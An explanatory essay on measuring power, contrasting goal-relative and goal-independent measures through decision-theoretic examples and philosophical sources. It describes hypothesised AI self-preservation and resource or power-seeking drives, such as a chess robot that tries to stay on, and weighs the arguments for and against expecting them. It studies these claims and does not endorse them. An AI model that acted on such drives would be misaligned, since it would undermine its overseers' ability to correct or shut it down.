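# Power as the Ability to Bring About Outcomes: Goal-Relative and Goal-Independent Measures

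## Two meanings of power, and the terms needed to compare them

Power, in general, is an agent's ability to affect how things turn out. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. The word covers two different abilities, and an example shows the difference. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. Ann can bring about only A, which is the outcome she wants. Bob can bring about whichever he chooses of B, C and D, but he also wants A, which he cannot bring about, and he doesn't care about the other three.

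*Goal-relative* power is the ability to attain the goals one actually has. By this measure, Ann has all the power she could use and Bob has none. *Goal-independent* power is how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about, whatever its goals, and by this measure Bob is well ahead. A change in an agent's goals can alter its goal-relative power without affecting its goal-independent power. If Ann wants B instead tomorrow, her goal-relative power drops from complete to nil, but her goal-independent power stays the same because she can still bring about the same outcomes.

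### Why the difference came to matter

The ambiguity does little harm in everyday talk, because speakers usually know roughly what the people they discuss want. It does more harm when someone tries to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals nobody knows, a problem that came up in discussions of artificial intelligence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", such as tendencies to protect themselves and acquire resources, which will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarized the reasoning with the example of a chess robot. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on.

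The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom credited Omohundro but disliked the word "drive", because nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves most people's goals fairly well.

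The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither writer put much emphasis on power by name. Later authors made it central, since survival, resources, information and intelligence all look like ways of having more of it. But Bostrom offered convergence as a way to predict an agent's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals, and nobody can work out an agent's goal-relative power without knowing its goals. For example, an observer who does not know what Ann and Bob want cannot tell which of them is well placed to get it. The prediction therefore needs a goal-independent measure of power, and it is not obvious what that measure should be.

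### Outcomes, lotteries and option sets

Tarsney sets out the decision-theoretic tools for building one in a form that assumes very little. An *outcome* is one complete way things may end up, described as finely as the model allows. If someone cares how a result came about, the description has to include that too. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. A *decision tree* is a diagram of successive choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face, which may include choosing at random.

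Suppose Carol has a job and is thinking of leaving it. She could end up in a new job, in her old job, or in no job. Her tree begins with a choice between staying and resigning. If she stays, she keeps her old job for certain. If she resigns, she finds no work with probability ½. Otherwise, a new employer makes her an offer and her old employer asks her back, and she then chooses between them.

Carol has two choices to plan for, with two possible actions at each, so she has four strategies that involve no randomising. Two of them begin with staying, and these come to the same thing because the later choice never arises. That leaves three different lotteries. Written as the probabilities of new job, old job and no job, in that order, they are:

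- stay: (0, 1, 0)
- resign, and take the new job if it comes: (½, 0, ½)
- resign, and go back to the old job if asked: (0, ½, ½)

The *option set* of a decision tree t, written L(t), is the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about by some strategy. It contains these three lotteries and many more, because Carol can randomise.

The lotteries over three outcomes can be pictured as points in a triangle, with one outcome at each corner. The closer a point is to a corner, the more probable that outcome is, and the centre gives each outcome a probability of one third. Staying puts Carol at the old-job corner. Resigning for the new job puts her at the midpoint of the side between "new" and "none", and resigning with a plan to return puts her at the midpoint of the side between "old" and "none".

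Suppose Carol tosses a fair coin at the outset, staying on heads and resigning for the new job on tails. Her lottery is the average of the lotteries for staying and resigning, (¼, ½, ¼), which lies halfway along the straight line between them. If one strategy yields lottery l and another yields lottery m, then following the first with probability p and the second otherwise yields p·l + (1 − p)·m. As p runs from 0 to 1, this traces the whole line from m to l. So an option set that contains two points also contains every point on the line between them. Mathematicians call such a set *convex*. Carol's option set is the filled triangle whose corners are her three basic lotteries, and it takes up a quarter of the area of the large triangle. She cannot reach the rest; for example, no strategy gives her a better than even chance of the new job.

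In these terms, Ann's option set is a single point, the certainty of A. Bob's is a full triangle with corners B, C and D, since he can choose any of the three for certain or any mixture of them. Tarsney similarly describes a dead agent as having only one lottery left, because it can do nothing more. Ann's option set is no larger than a dead agent's, which is a first reason to hesitate before calling her powerful, even if she is content.

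### Where goals come in

Nothing so far depends on what Carol wants. A *utility function* represents her goals by giving each outcome a number for how much she values it. These numbers can run from 0 to 1 without loss of generality. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of these numbers, and the standard assumption is that an agent picks a strategy that maximizes it.

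Suppose Carol values the new job at 1, the old one at 0.4 and no job at 0. Staying is then worth 0.4 to her, resigning for the new job is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and resigning with a plan to return is worth 0.2, so she resigns for the new job. If she valued the old job at 0.6 instead, she would stay, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Someone else in the same position who values no job at 1, the old job at 0.4 and the new job at 0 should resign and plan to return, for an expected utility of 0.7. The option set is the same in all three cases, but the best point in it is different each time. Randomising makes the region larger but never raises the highest expected utility in it. With Carol's original values, a coin toss between staying and resigning for the new job is worth 0.45, halfway between 0.4 and 0.5.

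The example also illustrates instrumental goals in this framework. Resigning leads to a smaller tree that still contains a choice, while staying leads to one that contains none. Carol values each tree at the expected utility of the best lottery it contains, and she chooses the better one. If she resigns, she does so for what she may be able to do afterwards. When the old job is worth 0.6 to her, she stays and gives up the later choice, which is right given her own utilities. Formally, the claim that agents tend to seek power is a claim about which of two such trees they are likely to prefer.

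Tarsney grants that maximising expected utility is a substantive assumption. It restricts how an agent pursues its goals but not what those goals are, so it suits an argument about agents whose goals are unknown. Real systems may still not satisfy it. Some writers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave as an expected utility maximiser because others could otherwise exploit it, but Tarsney is sceptical of that argument.

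### Ability, exercise and resources

An option set lists what an agent could do, most of which it may never do. In *Power: A Radical View* (second edition, 2005), the social theorist Steven Lukes calls power a potentiality that may never become actual. He cites the philosopher Anthony Kenny on two ways of overlooking this. One is to reduce a power to its exercise, as Hume did when he dismissed the distinction between them as frivolous. The other is to reduce a power to its *vehicle*, the thing that supplies it, as Descartes did when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties.

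It is easy to confuse having power with exercising it when someone holds back. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023) imagine someone who could become king of the world and declines. They count this person as powerful, though less so than a reigning king, who can direct the world's resources more easily. The difference lies in their option sets. If taking the throne required no effort or resources, happened instantly and was certain to succeed, the person who declined would have every lottery open to the king for as long as the offer stood. Any options this person lacks are therefore due to the effort, resources, time and risk involved in becoming king.

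How much an agent is able to do also depends on where the tree starts and how far it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts a trained tennis player standing at the service line, racquet in hand, with an equally good player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability to serve now. Option sets describe specific abilities, since they start from a given situation. But if the tree is long enough for the second player to find a racquet and reach a court, her options include serving too. The same entry describes a thin sense of "able" in which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one. This sense causes no problem if options are treated as lotteries, because the roller was only able to give a six a probability of one in six.

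Resources are the vehicle that people most often mistake for power itself, because money and troops are easier to count than abilities. But a resource's usefulness depends on its owner's goals and skills. Levinstein and Rushing remark that money is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and that a car gets a person to work on time far more reliably if the person can drive. Because usefulness depends partly on skill, even a goal-independent measure cannot simply add up possessions.

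An agent's power can also depend on other people. In *The role of power in social explanation*, the philosopher Torsten Menge (2017) describes a boss who can fire her employees only because her colleagues carry out her decisions, which they do only because they are fond of her and hate to see her sad. She can fire people today, but she would lose that ability if she became less lovable. A boss backed by the law and a contract might have the same options this week and much more secure ones next year, but only a tree that extends into next year would show the difference.

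In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, the political scientist Keith Dowding (2008) defends resources as a measure of power against the political theorist Peter Morriss, who held that reducing power to resources is a fallacy. Dowding's condition is that resources be measured relationally, because the power of money depends on how much of it everyone else has. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the main attraction of counting resources, which was not having to study the rest of the situation. Someone who knows how a sum of money compares with what others have, and what they are likely to do with it, already has much of the information needed to draw the decision tree.

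### The main positions and what they disagree about

Proposals for measuring power differ in how they evaluate the option set. A goal-relative measure scores the best available lottery by the agent's own utility function. The others leave that function out. One approach ranks a situation as more powerful than another only if its option set includes everything in the other's. Another counts the outcomes the agent can reach. A related measure, *empowerment*, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into later states. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Its measure, POWER, is essentially the best value attainable from a state, averaged over many goals the agent might have. This average requires a *prior over goals*, an observer's probability distribution over what the agent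 may want.

| What is measured | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility, with A worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inclusion of one option set in the other | no ranking | no ranking |
| Outcomes the agent can make certain | 1 | 3 |
| Information that actions can carry into the outcome | 0 bits | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Average success, if each outcome is equally likely to be the only one wanted | ¼ | ¾ |

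The measures in the last three rows give the same result for Bob, but this is an easy case, and they can give different results when chance plays a larger part.

Tarsney proves that, without further information about agents' likely goals, no goal-independent measure can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants the power to avoid the few disastrous ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the power to bring about the few very good ones. Some situations offer more of the first power but less of the second, so which situation an agent prefers can depend on its goals.

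People also disagree about whether agents with unknown goals will choose more power when they can get it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that they will. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for many goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of getting caught.

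The remaining dispute is whether power in this sense is power over people. Bob's need not be, since his three outcomes might be three colours for his own front door. Levinstein and Rushing hold that the power that matters most for human survival is control over resources humanity needs, and that an agent can put itself in a strong position to reach its goals without seeking that control. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that this needs a separate argument, because an agent might equally want to be in the best position to save the whales.

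## Power as getting what one wants

Some of the best-known definitions of power are goal-relative. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined a man's power as his "present means" of obtaining "some future apparent good". The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to him. Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people get through their natural powers or by fortune and can use to get more power. Hobbes compared this growth to a heavy body picking up speed as it moves.

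The definition mentions a goal, but Hobbes's examples hardly do. Friends and servants count as power because they are "strengths united", and he did not ask what anyone might want them for. He paid more attention to circumstances. Riches are power if their owner is generous, since generosity wins friends, but a miser's riches only attract envy. In a later passage, which SparkNotes' *Human Nature* quotes, Hobbes explained that even people with moderate wants keep seeking power because they cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more.

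In "The Forms of Power", a chapter of his book *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, the first has more power. Russell saw no exact way to compare people who achieve different things, such as two artists who both want to paint good pictures and become rich, when one only paints good pictures and the other only gets rich. But he thought we could say roughly that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves only a few.

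Taken literally, this definition reduces power to its exercise. It also leaves out effects nobody intended. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) ask whether investors exercise power when their decisions put people they have never heard of out of work.

Even so, the goal-relative view has several points in its favour. If Bob can paint his front door any of three colours and doesn't care which, that choice hardly seems to make him powerful. People mostly value power for what it gets them. Russell thought it natural to desire power, except where timidity interferes, because it lets people realise more of their desires. Lukes and Haglund reject the idea that power must serve its holder's wants, but they grant that someone who always loses is hardly powerful. A goal-relative measure also compares situations as the agent itself does, by how well it could do in them by its own standards.

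### Two ways to put a number on it

The simplest formal version uses the option set L(t). An agent's power in decision tree t is the highest expected utility of any lottery in the set:

power(t, u) = the maximum, over lotteries l in L(t), of Σ l(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and u is the agent's actual utility function. With her original values, Carol has power 0.5, the expected utility of resigning for the new job. New options can never lower this number, but they raise it only if one of them beats her current best. If her old employer withdrew the promise to take her back, Carol's power would still be 0.5, since she never meant to return. Critics also complain that this kind of measure makes it trivially true that agents seek power.

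Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of outcomes. It starts from the outcome the agent actually reached. One counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as this one, including the outcome itself, and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of that share:

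optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent ranks them without ties. If it reaches the best one, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The 32nd best outcome scores 5 bits, the 512th best scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means the share is half as large. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the shares can be extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a share of one in a trillion scores about 40 bits.

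The score describes a single result, which may be due to luck. An agent that picks among the 1,024 outcomes at random will average about 1.4 bits, and it will score the full 10 about once in 1,024 attempts. A measure of ability would have to depend on what the agent can reliably achieve. Yudkowsky suggested a similar measure for cases where the agent's utility function and the probable consequences of its plans are known. It measures how unusually high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

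The measure also depends on identifying the agent's preferences correctly. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses is a 30-bit achievement for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, so an observer who may choose the goal after seeing the result can find optimisation anywhere. To guard against this, Yudkowsky requires that a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of what happens by enough to make up for its own length. When the preferences are unknown, the observer must use some of the evidence to infer them before using the rest to estimate power.

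Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised two relevant cases. In one, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It could vaporise the coin and build vast machinery to make sure, and it would still score only about 1 bit, because half the possible outcomes already satisfied its goal. In the other, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so has more optimisation power than Einstein. The reader meant this as an objection to measuring intelligence in bits, and it is a good one, but the village idiot does seem to have more power than Einstein. The coin case is more awkward for a measure of power, because an AI that can do all this can plainly affect much besides the coin.

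### Success when circumstances change

An agent can score well on either measure even if its result depended on everything going smoothly. By contrast, an agent has what Levinstein and Rushing call *goal robust power* if it is well placed to achieve its goals over the long run in varying circumstances. At the limit, it gets what it wants whatever happens.

Their example is two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. If the bus runs, both arrive, so a measure based on results does not distinguish them. But the one with the money is more powerful, because she can change her plan. If the bus breaks down one day in ten, and nothing else can go wrong, she will reach the airport every time and the other traveller nine times in ten. The order in which someone tries the options can also matter. Levinstein and Rushing suggest trying the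 train first, since the taxi is still available if the train fails, while setting off by taxi or bus rules out the train.

If the two travellers care only about arriving, a decision tree that includes the breakdown already gives them different expected utilities, 1 and 0.9. So robustness is partly a reason to include such events in the tree. It becomes a separate consideration when the best plan is fragile, an exception that Levinstein and Rushing allow for. Suppose a gambler values a fortune at 1, a modest living at 0.1 and ruin at 0. A bet that brings a fortune one time in eight, and otherwise ruin, has an expected utility of 0.125. This is more than the 0.1 from a modest living that is safe in every circumstance, so the gambler maximises expected utility by giving up robustness.

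What makes an agent robust depends on the task. Someone making a sandwich from ingredients already in the kitchen can simply make it. A chess player in the opening cannot foresee the moves that will lead to checkmate, so they try to control the centre of the board, which helps against most of what the opponent might do. Levinstein and Rushing therefore expect capable agents with a given goal to converge on robust plans, but not necessarily on particular things such as money or influence. Hobbes reasoned similarly when he explained why people with moderate wants seek more power, although he expected them to pursue riches and command.

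Goal robust power varies the circumstances but keeps the goal fixed. It starts from the agent's own goal, unlike the other two notions that Levinstein and Rushing distinguish, which are control over resources and usefulness for many goals.

### Gaining power by wanting less

If power is the ability to get what one wants, people can gain power just by changing what they want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised the same problem about freedom. If people are free whenever nothing stops them from doing what they want, a slave could become free by giving up every desire that his master frustrates, and a despot could free his subjects by training them to want less.

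Suppose that a slave's life could go in any of 1,024 ways, and that his master has already decided which. The slave cannot change this, so his option set is a single point, but his scores on the measures of power still depend on his attitude.

| The slave's attitude | Highest expected utility | Optimisation power | Lives he can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks this life last | 0 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Values all 1,024 lives fully | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
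| Ranks this life above all the others | 1 | 10 bits | 1 |

If power is getting what one wants, a slave becomes as powerful as anyone can be once he is content. Measuring optimisation power instead partly avoids this problem, because a slave who is happy with any outcome scores zero. But if he comes to prefer exactly the life he has, he gets the maximum score on this measure too, even though he did nothing to bring that life about.

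Lukes and Haglund call such changes *adaptive preferences* and give the example of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. They add that other people's power can shape wants, most simply when censorship deceives someone about what is possible. In that case a goal-relative measure counts the master's power as the slave's.

A defender of the view could measure the slave's power by the goals he had before he adapted. This works if he once had other goals and somebody knows what they were, but not for a person who grew up in slavery and never formed other goals. Lukes and Haglund would look at his interests, which may differ from his wants. They accept that judging interests involves value judgements that others may dispute.

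The defender could also accept the result. A fully content slave who maximises expected utility has no reason to change anything, and the first measure correctly reflects this. That may be all one needs to predict what he will do. But the number then measures how good his situation is by his own standards, so "power" is a misleading name for it.

### What one would get if one wanted something else

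In *Toward a theory of social power*, Alvin Goldman (1972) wanted a theory that would help with questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country and how equality of power bears on justice. A theory that counted contented subjects as powerful would be of little use for either. Goldman kept the connection between power and wants, but held that an agent's power depends on what it would get if it wanted something else, as well as on whether it gets what it actually wants.

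This resolves the case of the slave, because he would not get any of the other 1,023 lives if he wanted it. Ann is in the same position. She can bring about only A, so she would get A if she wanted it, but not B, C or D. Bob would get B, C or D if he wanted it, and those are exactly the outcomes he can bring about. Asking which wants would be satisfied therefore amounts to listing the outcomes a person can bring about.

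The same holds when chance is involved. Suppose an observer cannot see Carol's decision tree but can ask how well she could do with any utility function. Her best expected utility would be ½ if she cared only about getting the new job, 1 if she cared only about the old job, and ½ if she cared only about being out of work. These answers do not rule out a lottery that gives her an even chance of either job and no risk of unemployment. But if she valued the new job at 1, the old one at ½ and no job at 0, that lottery would be worth ¾ to her. The best she can actually do with those values is ½, so the lottery cannot be among her options.

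Each further question can rule out more of the lotteries that Carol cannot reach. For a finite tree, the answers to Goldman's question for all possible utility functions together determine the option set exactly, that is, the full range of lotteries that the agent can bring about. This follows from the standard geometric result that a closed convex set is determined by how far it extends in every direction, since each utility function picks out a direction. The agent's actual goals are included, but only as one set of goals among all the possible ones.

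One difficulty is that changing an agent's wants may also change what it can do. A politician may owe her influence to a party that supports her because of what she wants. If she came to want the opposite and said so, the party would desert her. If she kept quiet, she might be able to use its support for her new purpose for a while. What she would get if she wanted something else therefore depends on whether she reveals the change. An option set gives the answer for the case where she keeps quiet, if the tree keeps the party's behaviour fixed until she acts.

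### Getting what one wants by luck

Hobbes counted good luck among the instrumental powers. The political philosopher Brian Barry separated luck from power in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. In Barry's terms, as Lukes and Haglund report them, *luck* is the probability of getting what one wants without trying, and *decisiveness* is the amount that trying adds to that probability. *Success*, the probability of getting what one wants if one does try, is the sum of the two.

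Suppose Dan sits on a committee of three and wants a motion to pass, which requires two votes in favour. Each of the other two members will vote for it independently with probability p. If Dan abstains, the motion passes only if both of them vote for it, which has probability p². If he votes in favour, it passes if at least one of them does too, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that exactly one of them votes in favour, so that Dan's vote decides the outcome.

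| Chance that each colleague is in favour | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Dan has the same single vote throughout, but his success falls from 99% to 19% as his colleagues turn against him. His decisiveness also changes with their opinions, so neither measures his power. For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it can overcome. Dan can overcome one opponent but not two. Suppose that Erin, who chairs a similar committee, can pass a motion with her vote alone, and so can overcome both of her colleagues. When colleagues are friendly, she succeeds 100% of the time and Dan 99%, so the difference in their power becomes obvious only when colleagues are hostile.

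Dowding makes the idea more explicit by defining power as the probability of getting what one wants, if one acts, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. If the four possible combinations of the other members' votes get equal weight, Dan's power is ¾ and Erin's is 1, whatever their colleagues actually think. This solves the problem of friendly colleagues but not that of the contented slave, because the agent's own wants stay fixed.

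Lukes and Haglund illustrate Barry's distinction with countries. If Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) applied the distinction to the European Parliament. They compared what it wanted from legislation with what it got, and asked how much of its success was due to its positions resembling those of other EU actors. They found that the Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, the procedure that made it a joint legislator, but that some of its success was luck.

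Luck is harder to distinguish from power when it lasts. Dowding holds that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives politicians electoral reasons to look after them, so capitalists need not intervene. They may also be powerful, depending on whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave, so capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their normal business. They also think that calling luck "systematic" stretches the word too far. On either view, whether capitalists are powerful depends on what they could do if politicians stopped obliging them, and how often they get what they want does not settle this.

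Barry's definitions also require a clear idea of what counts as not trying. Lukes and Haglund point out that one can describe a vote as a failure to abstain and an abstention as a failure to vote, and that the United States showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Carol's case has the same ambiguity. If she keeps her old job by doing nothing, she starts from an expected utility of 0.4, and her efforts add 0.1. But if her contract is about to run out and she has to renew it to stay, doing nothing leaves her without a job, and her efforts add the whole 0.5. Her expected utility ends up at 0.5 in both cases, but luck accounts for 0.4 of it in the first and none in the second.

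### Ability rather than satisfaction

The political theorist Peter Morriss (1987) took the argument away from satisfaction altogether. He began *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* by asking why people have concepts of power at all. He answered that they use them for several purposes, and that for each purpose power is best thought of as a form of ability.

Purposes that support his view are easy to find. Someone deciding whether to trust a neighbour with a key needs to know what the neighbour could do with it, and hearing that he is currently content offers little reassurance. Someone asking whether a bystander is to blame for a drowning needs to know whether she could have saved the swimmer. If she could not, how much she wanted to makes no difference, and if she could, getting what she wanted by staying on the bank does not excuse her. In both cases, information about satisfied wants is either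 irrelevant or useful only for guessing what someone will do with an ability.

Ability and success are difficult to keep apart in practice, even for Morriss, who insists on the difference. *The Uses of 'Power' (1988)*, a review article, noted that one of his indices included success that fell outside "ableness" (roughly, what a person has both the ability and the opportunity to do), but that he still called it an index of ableness.

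The issue came up again in a dispute over *power indices*, which measure how much a voter can affect decisions under a given voting rule. The Banzhaf index, for example, is based on the combinations of other people's votes in which the voter would be decisive. For Dan, these are two of the four. Critics objected that such indices ignore what the players want and so miss the strategic interaction between them. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, defended the older approach, arguing that power in the fundamental sense is a "generic ability" and that a player's own preferences have no place in measuring it. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, called this exclusion dogmatic.

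Braham and Holler's position fits Dan's committee better, provided its members vote independently. His colleagues' opinions, like the state of the bus in the airport example, are part of his situation and affect what he can bring about, whereas his own opinion affects only how he votes. Napel and Widgrén have a stronger case when players try to anticipate one another. If Dan's colleagues know what he wants and draft the motion accordingly, his preferences help determine which motion he gets to vote on. One can still describe his options without saying which he prefers, but one may need to know what his colleagues believe about his preferences to identify those options.

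## The case for measuring power without the agent's goals

Someone who knows what Dan wants can measure his power by his chances of getting it or by what his vote can do. A forecaster who has no idea what he wants can use only the second method. This is the main argument for goal-independent measures, and Tarsney puts it briefly: if a notion of power is meant to support predictions about agents with unknown goals, an agent's power shouldn't depend on those goals. Step by step, the argument is:

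1. An observer wants to predict which of two situations an agent will choose, using the rule that agents tend to choose more power.
2. To apply the rule, the observer must first work out which situation offers more power.
3. If the answer depends on the agent's goals, the observer needs to know those goals to find it.
4. The observer doesn't know them.
5. So the rule is useless to the observer unless some measure can rank the situations without them.

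Suppose Fay can take over either Ann's position, which leads to A, or Bob's, which gives a free choice of B, C and D. On a goal-relative measure, Ann's position gives Fay more power if A is her favourite outcome, and Bob's does otherwise. Predicting that Fay will choose more power then just means predicting that she will choose the position that lets her get her favourite outcome, which anyone could do without a theory of power.

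### Usefulness by definition

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes a related objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, because such an ability can help and can't hurt. Gallow points out that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, provided they have no drawbacks. Usefulness in this sense is therefore not a reason to expect a superintelligent AI to seek any of these things, including power.

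Goal-relative power has the same defect when it is formally defined as the highest expected utility available. An expected utility maximiser by definition chooses the tree where this number is highest, so saying that she chooses more power repeats the assumption that she maximises expected utility. Carol "seeks power" whether she resigns or stays, as long as the choice is best by her own standards.

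This matters because people can become too confident in a claim by confusing it with one that is true by definition. Tarsney quotes Joseph Carlsmith, who has written about the risk of power-seeking AI, as holding that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is correct if power means whatever helps with the objective in question. But it doesn't follow that money or political influence will help, and people who worry about someone seeking power usually mean things like these. Gallow adds that we don't know what this kind of power would look like for an agent unless we know the agent's ends. For example, it might be a cabin in the woods for someone who wants to be left alone.

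Defining power as having more options avoids the problem, because power can then be useless or even harmful. For example, Gallow notes that more options take longer to consider, and that having more options than other people may cause resentment. Tarsney's measures compare option sets without mentioning the agent's goals. Tarsney grants that the first theorems about these measures are elementary, but the theorems can at least be used to make predictions, because an observer can compare two option sets before learning what anyone wants.

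A suitable measure provides the ranking needed in step 2, but it doesn't establish the rule in step 1. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad made the same point with the bank robbery, explaining that agents have several goals at once and may not be willing to sacrifice the others.

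### Three ways a measure can depend on goals

The observer in the argument lacks only knowledge of the agent's actual goals. The argument therefore excludes measures that require this knowledge, but it allows measures that depend on an observer's prior over goals and measures that don't refer to goals at all.

Levinstein and Rushing describe a measure they call *goal agnostic power*, which uses a prior. An agent has this power if it will probably get what it wants, according to the observer's probabilities rather than its own. They point out that we usually have some idea of what others want. A stranger probably wants food or social status, and probably doesn't want the number of carbon atoms on earth to be prime.

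The choice between Ann's position and Bob's shows how much a prior can matter. Suppose Fay wants exactly one of the four outcomes and doesn't care about the rest. If one observer thinks she is equally likely to want any of the four, her average chance of success is ¼ in Ann's position and ¾ in Bob's. A second observer has heard Fay talk about A and thinks the probability that she wants it is 0.9. For this observer, the averages are 0.9 in Ann's position and 0.1 in Bob's. The two observers disagree about which position is more powerful, although they agree about what Fay could do in each.

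That would be strange if power were a fact about Fay's situation, but it is less strange if the purpose is forecasting, since forecasts normally depend on what the forecaster knows. If the second observer's prior is a good one, people like Fay will choose Ann's position nine times out of ten. Counting outcomes requires no prior and gives every observer the same answer, 1 for Ann's position and 3 for Bob's. But a forecast that Fay will choose the position with the higher count would be wrong nine times out of ten. Leaving goals out is therefore a disadvantage when the observer knows something about them.

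The case for ignoring an agent's goals completely is strongest when an observer knows nothing about them, and it weakens as the observer learns more. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something else. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random, and allows that those agents may predictably dislike seeking power.

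Step 3 of the argument also has an exception. Suppose Bob's position offered A as well as B, C and D. Whatever Fay wanted, she could then do at least as well there as in Ann's position, and the observer could tell this without knowing her goals, even on a goal-relative measure. Comparing option sets by inclusion relies on such cases. The observer has to know or guess her goals only when some possible goals would favour one position and some the other.

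### Why ignorance suggests treating outcomes alike

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals needs a way to represent that ignorance. Tarsney uses a prior over possible utility functions and proposes three conditions on it. The first is symmetry, or permutation invariance, which means that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as probable as the same utilities assigned in a different order. The second is that every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. The third is that utility functions that assign every outcome the same utility have probability zero, since a system that didn't care about anything would hardly be an agent. Tarsney doesn't assume that all utility functions are equally likely, or that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of another.

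Suppose an observer knows that Carol values her three possible outcomes at 1, 0.4 and 0, but doesn't know which outcome has which value. There are six ways to assign the values, and by symmetry each has a probability of one sixth.

| New job | Old job | No job | Carol's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | resign |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | resign |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | stay |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | resign |
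| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | resign |

She resigns in four of the six cases, so the observer should put the chance that she resigns at two thirds. If the middle value were 0.6 instead of 0.4, she would stay in the first case too, and the chance would fall to one half. In the last case she would still resign, because resigning with a plan to return would be worth 0.8 to her and staying only 0.6. Symmetry determines how the values are spread over the outcomes but not what the values are, and the forecast can depend on them.

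Someone with a full prior over goals can use this calculation to work out how likely each choice is without measuring power. A measure of power would still be a useful shortcut, especially if it gave the right answer for many different priors, because observers then wouldn't have to settle on one.

Because the prior is symmetric, Tarsney requires that two option sets count as equal in power whenever relabelling the outcomes turns one into the other. Suppose Fay has to choose between two positions, one offering a free choice between A and B and the other a free choice between C and D. For any utility function that favours the first position, swapping the values of A and C, and of B and D, produces a utility function that favours the second by the same amount. A symmetric prior makes the two functions equally probable. This holds for every such pair, so the observer has to regard both positions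 as equally likely to be chosen and has no basis for calling one of them more powerful.

The requirement rests on two disputable assumptions, one of which is that having no information about an agent's goals is a reason to treat all outcomes alike. An observer could instead decline to assign any probabilities until they knew more about where the goals came from. Treating outcomes alike does at least avoid building in an unjustifiable preference for one of them.

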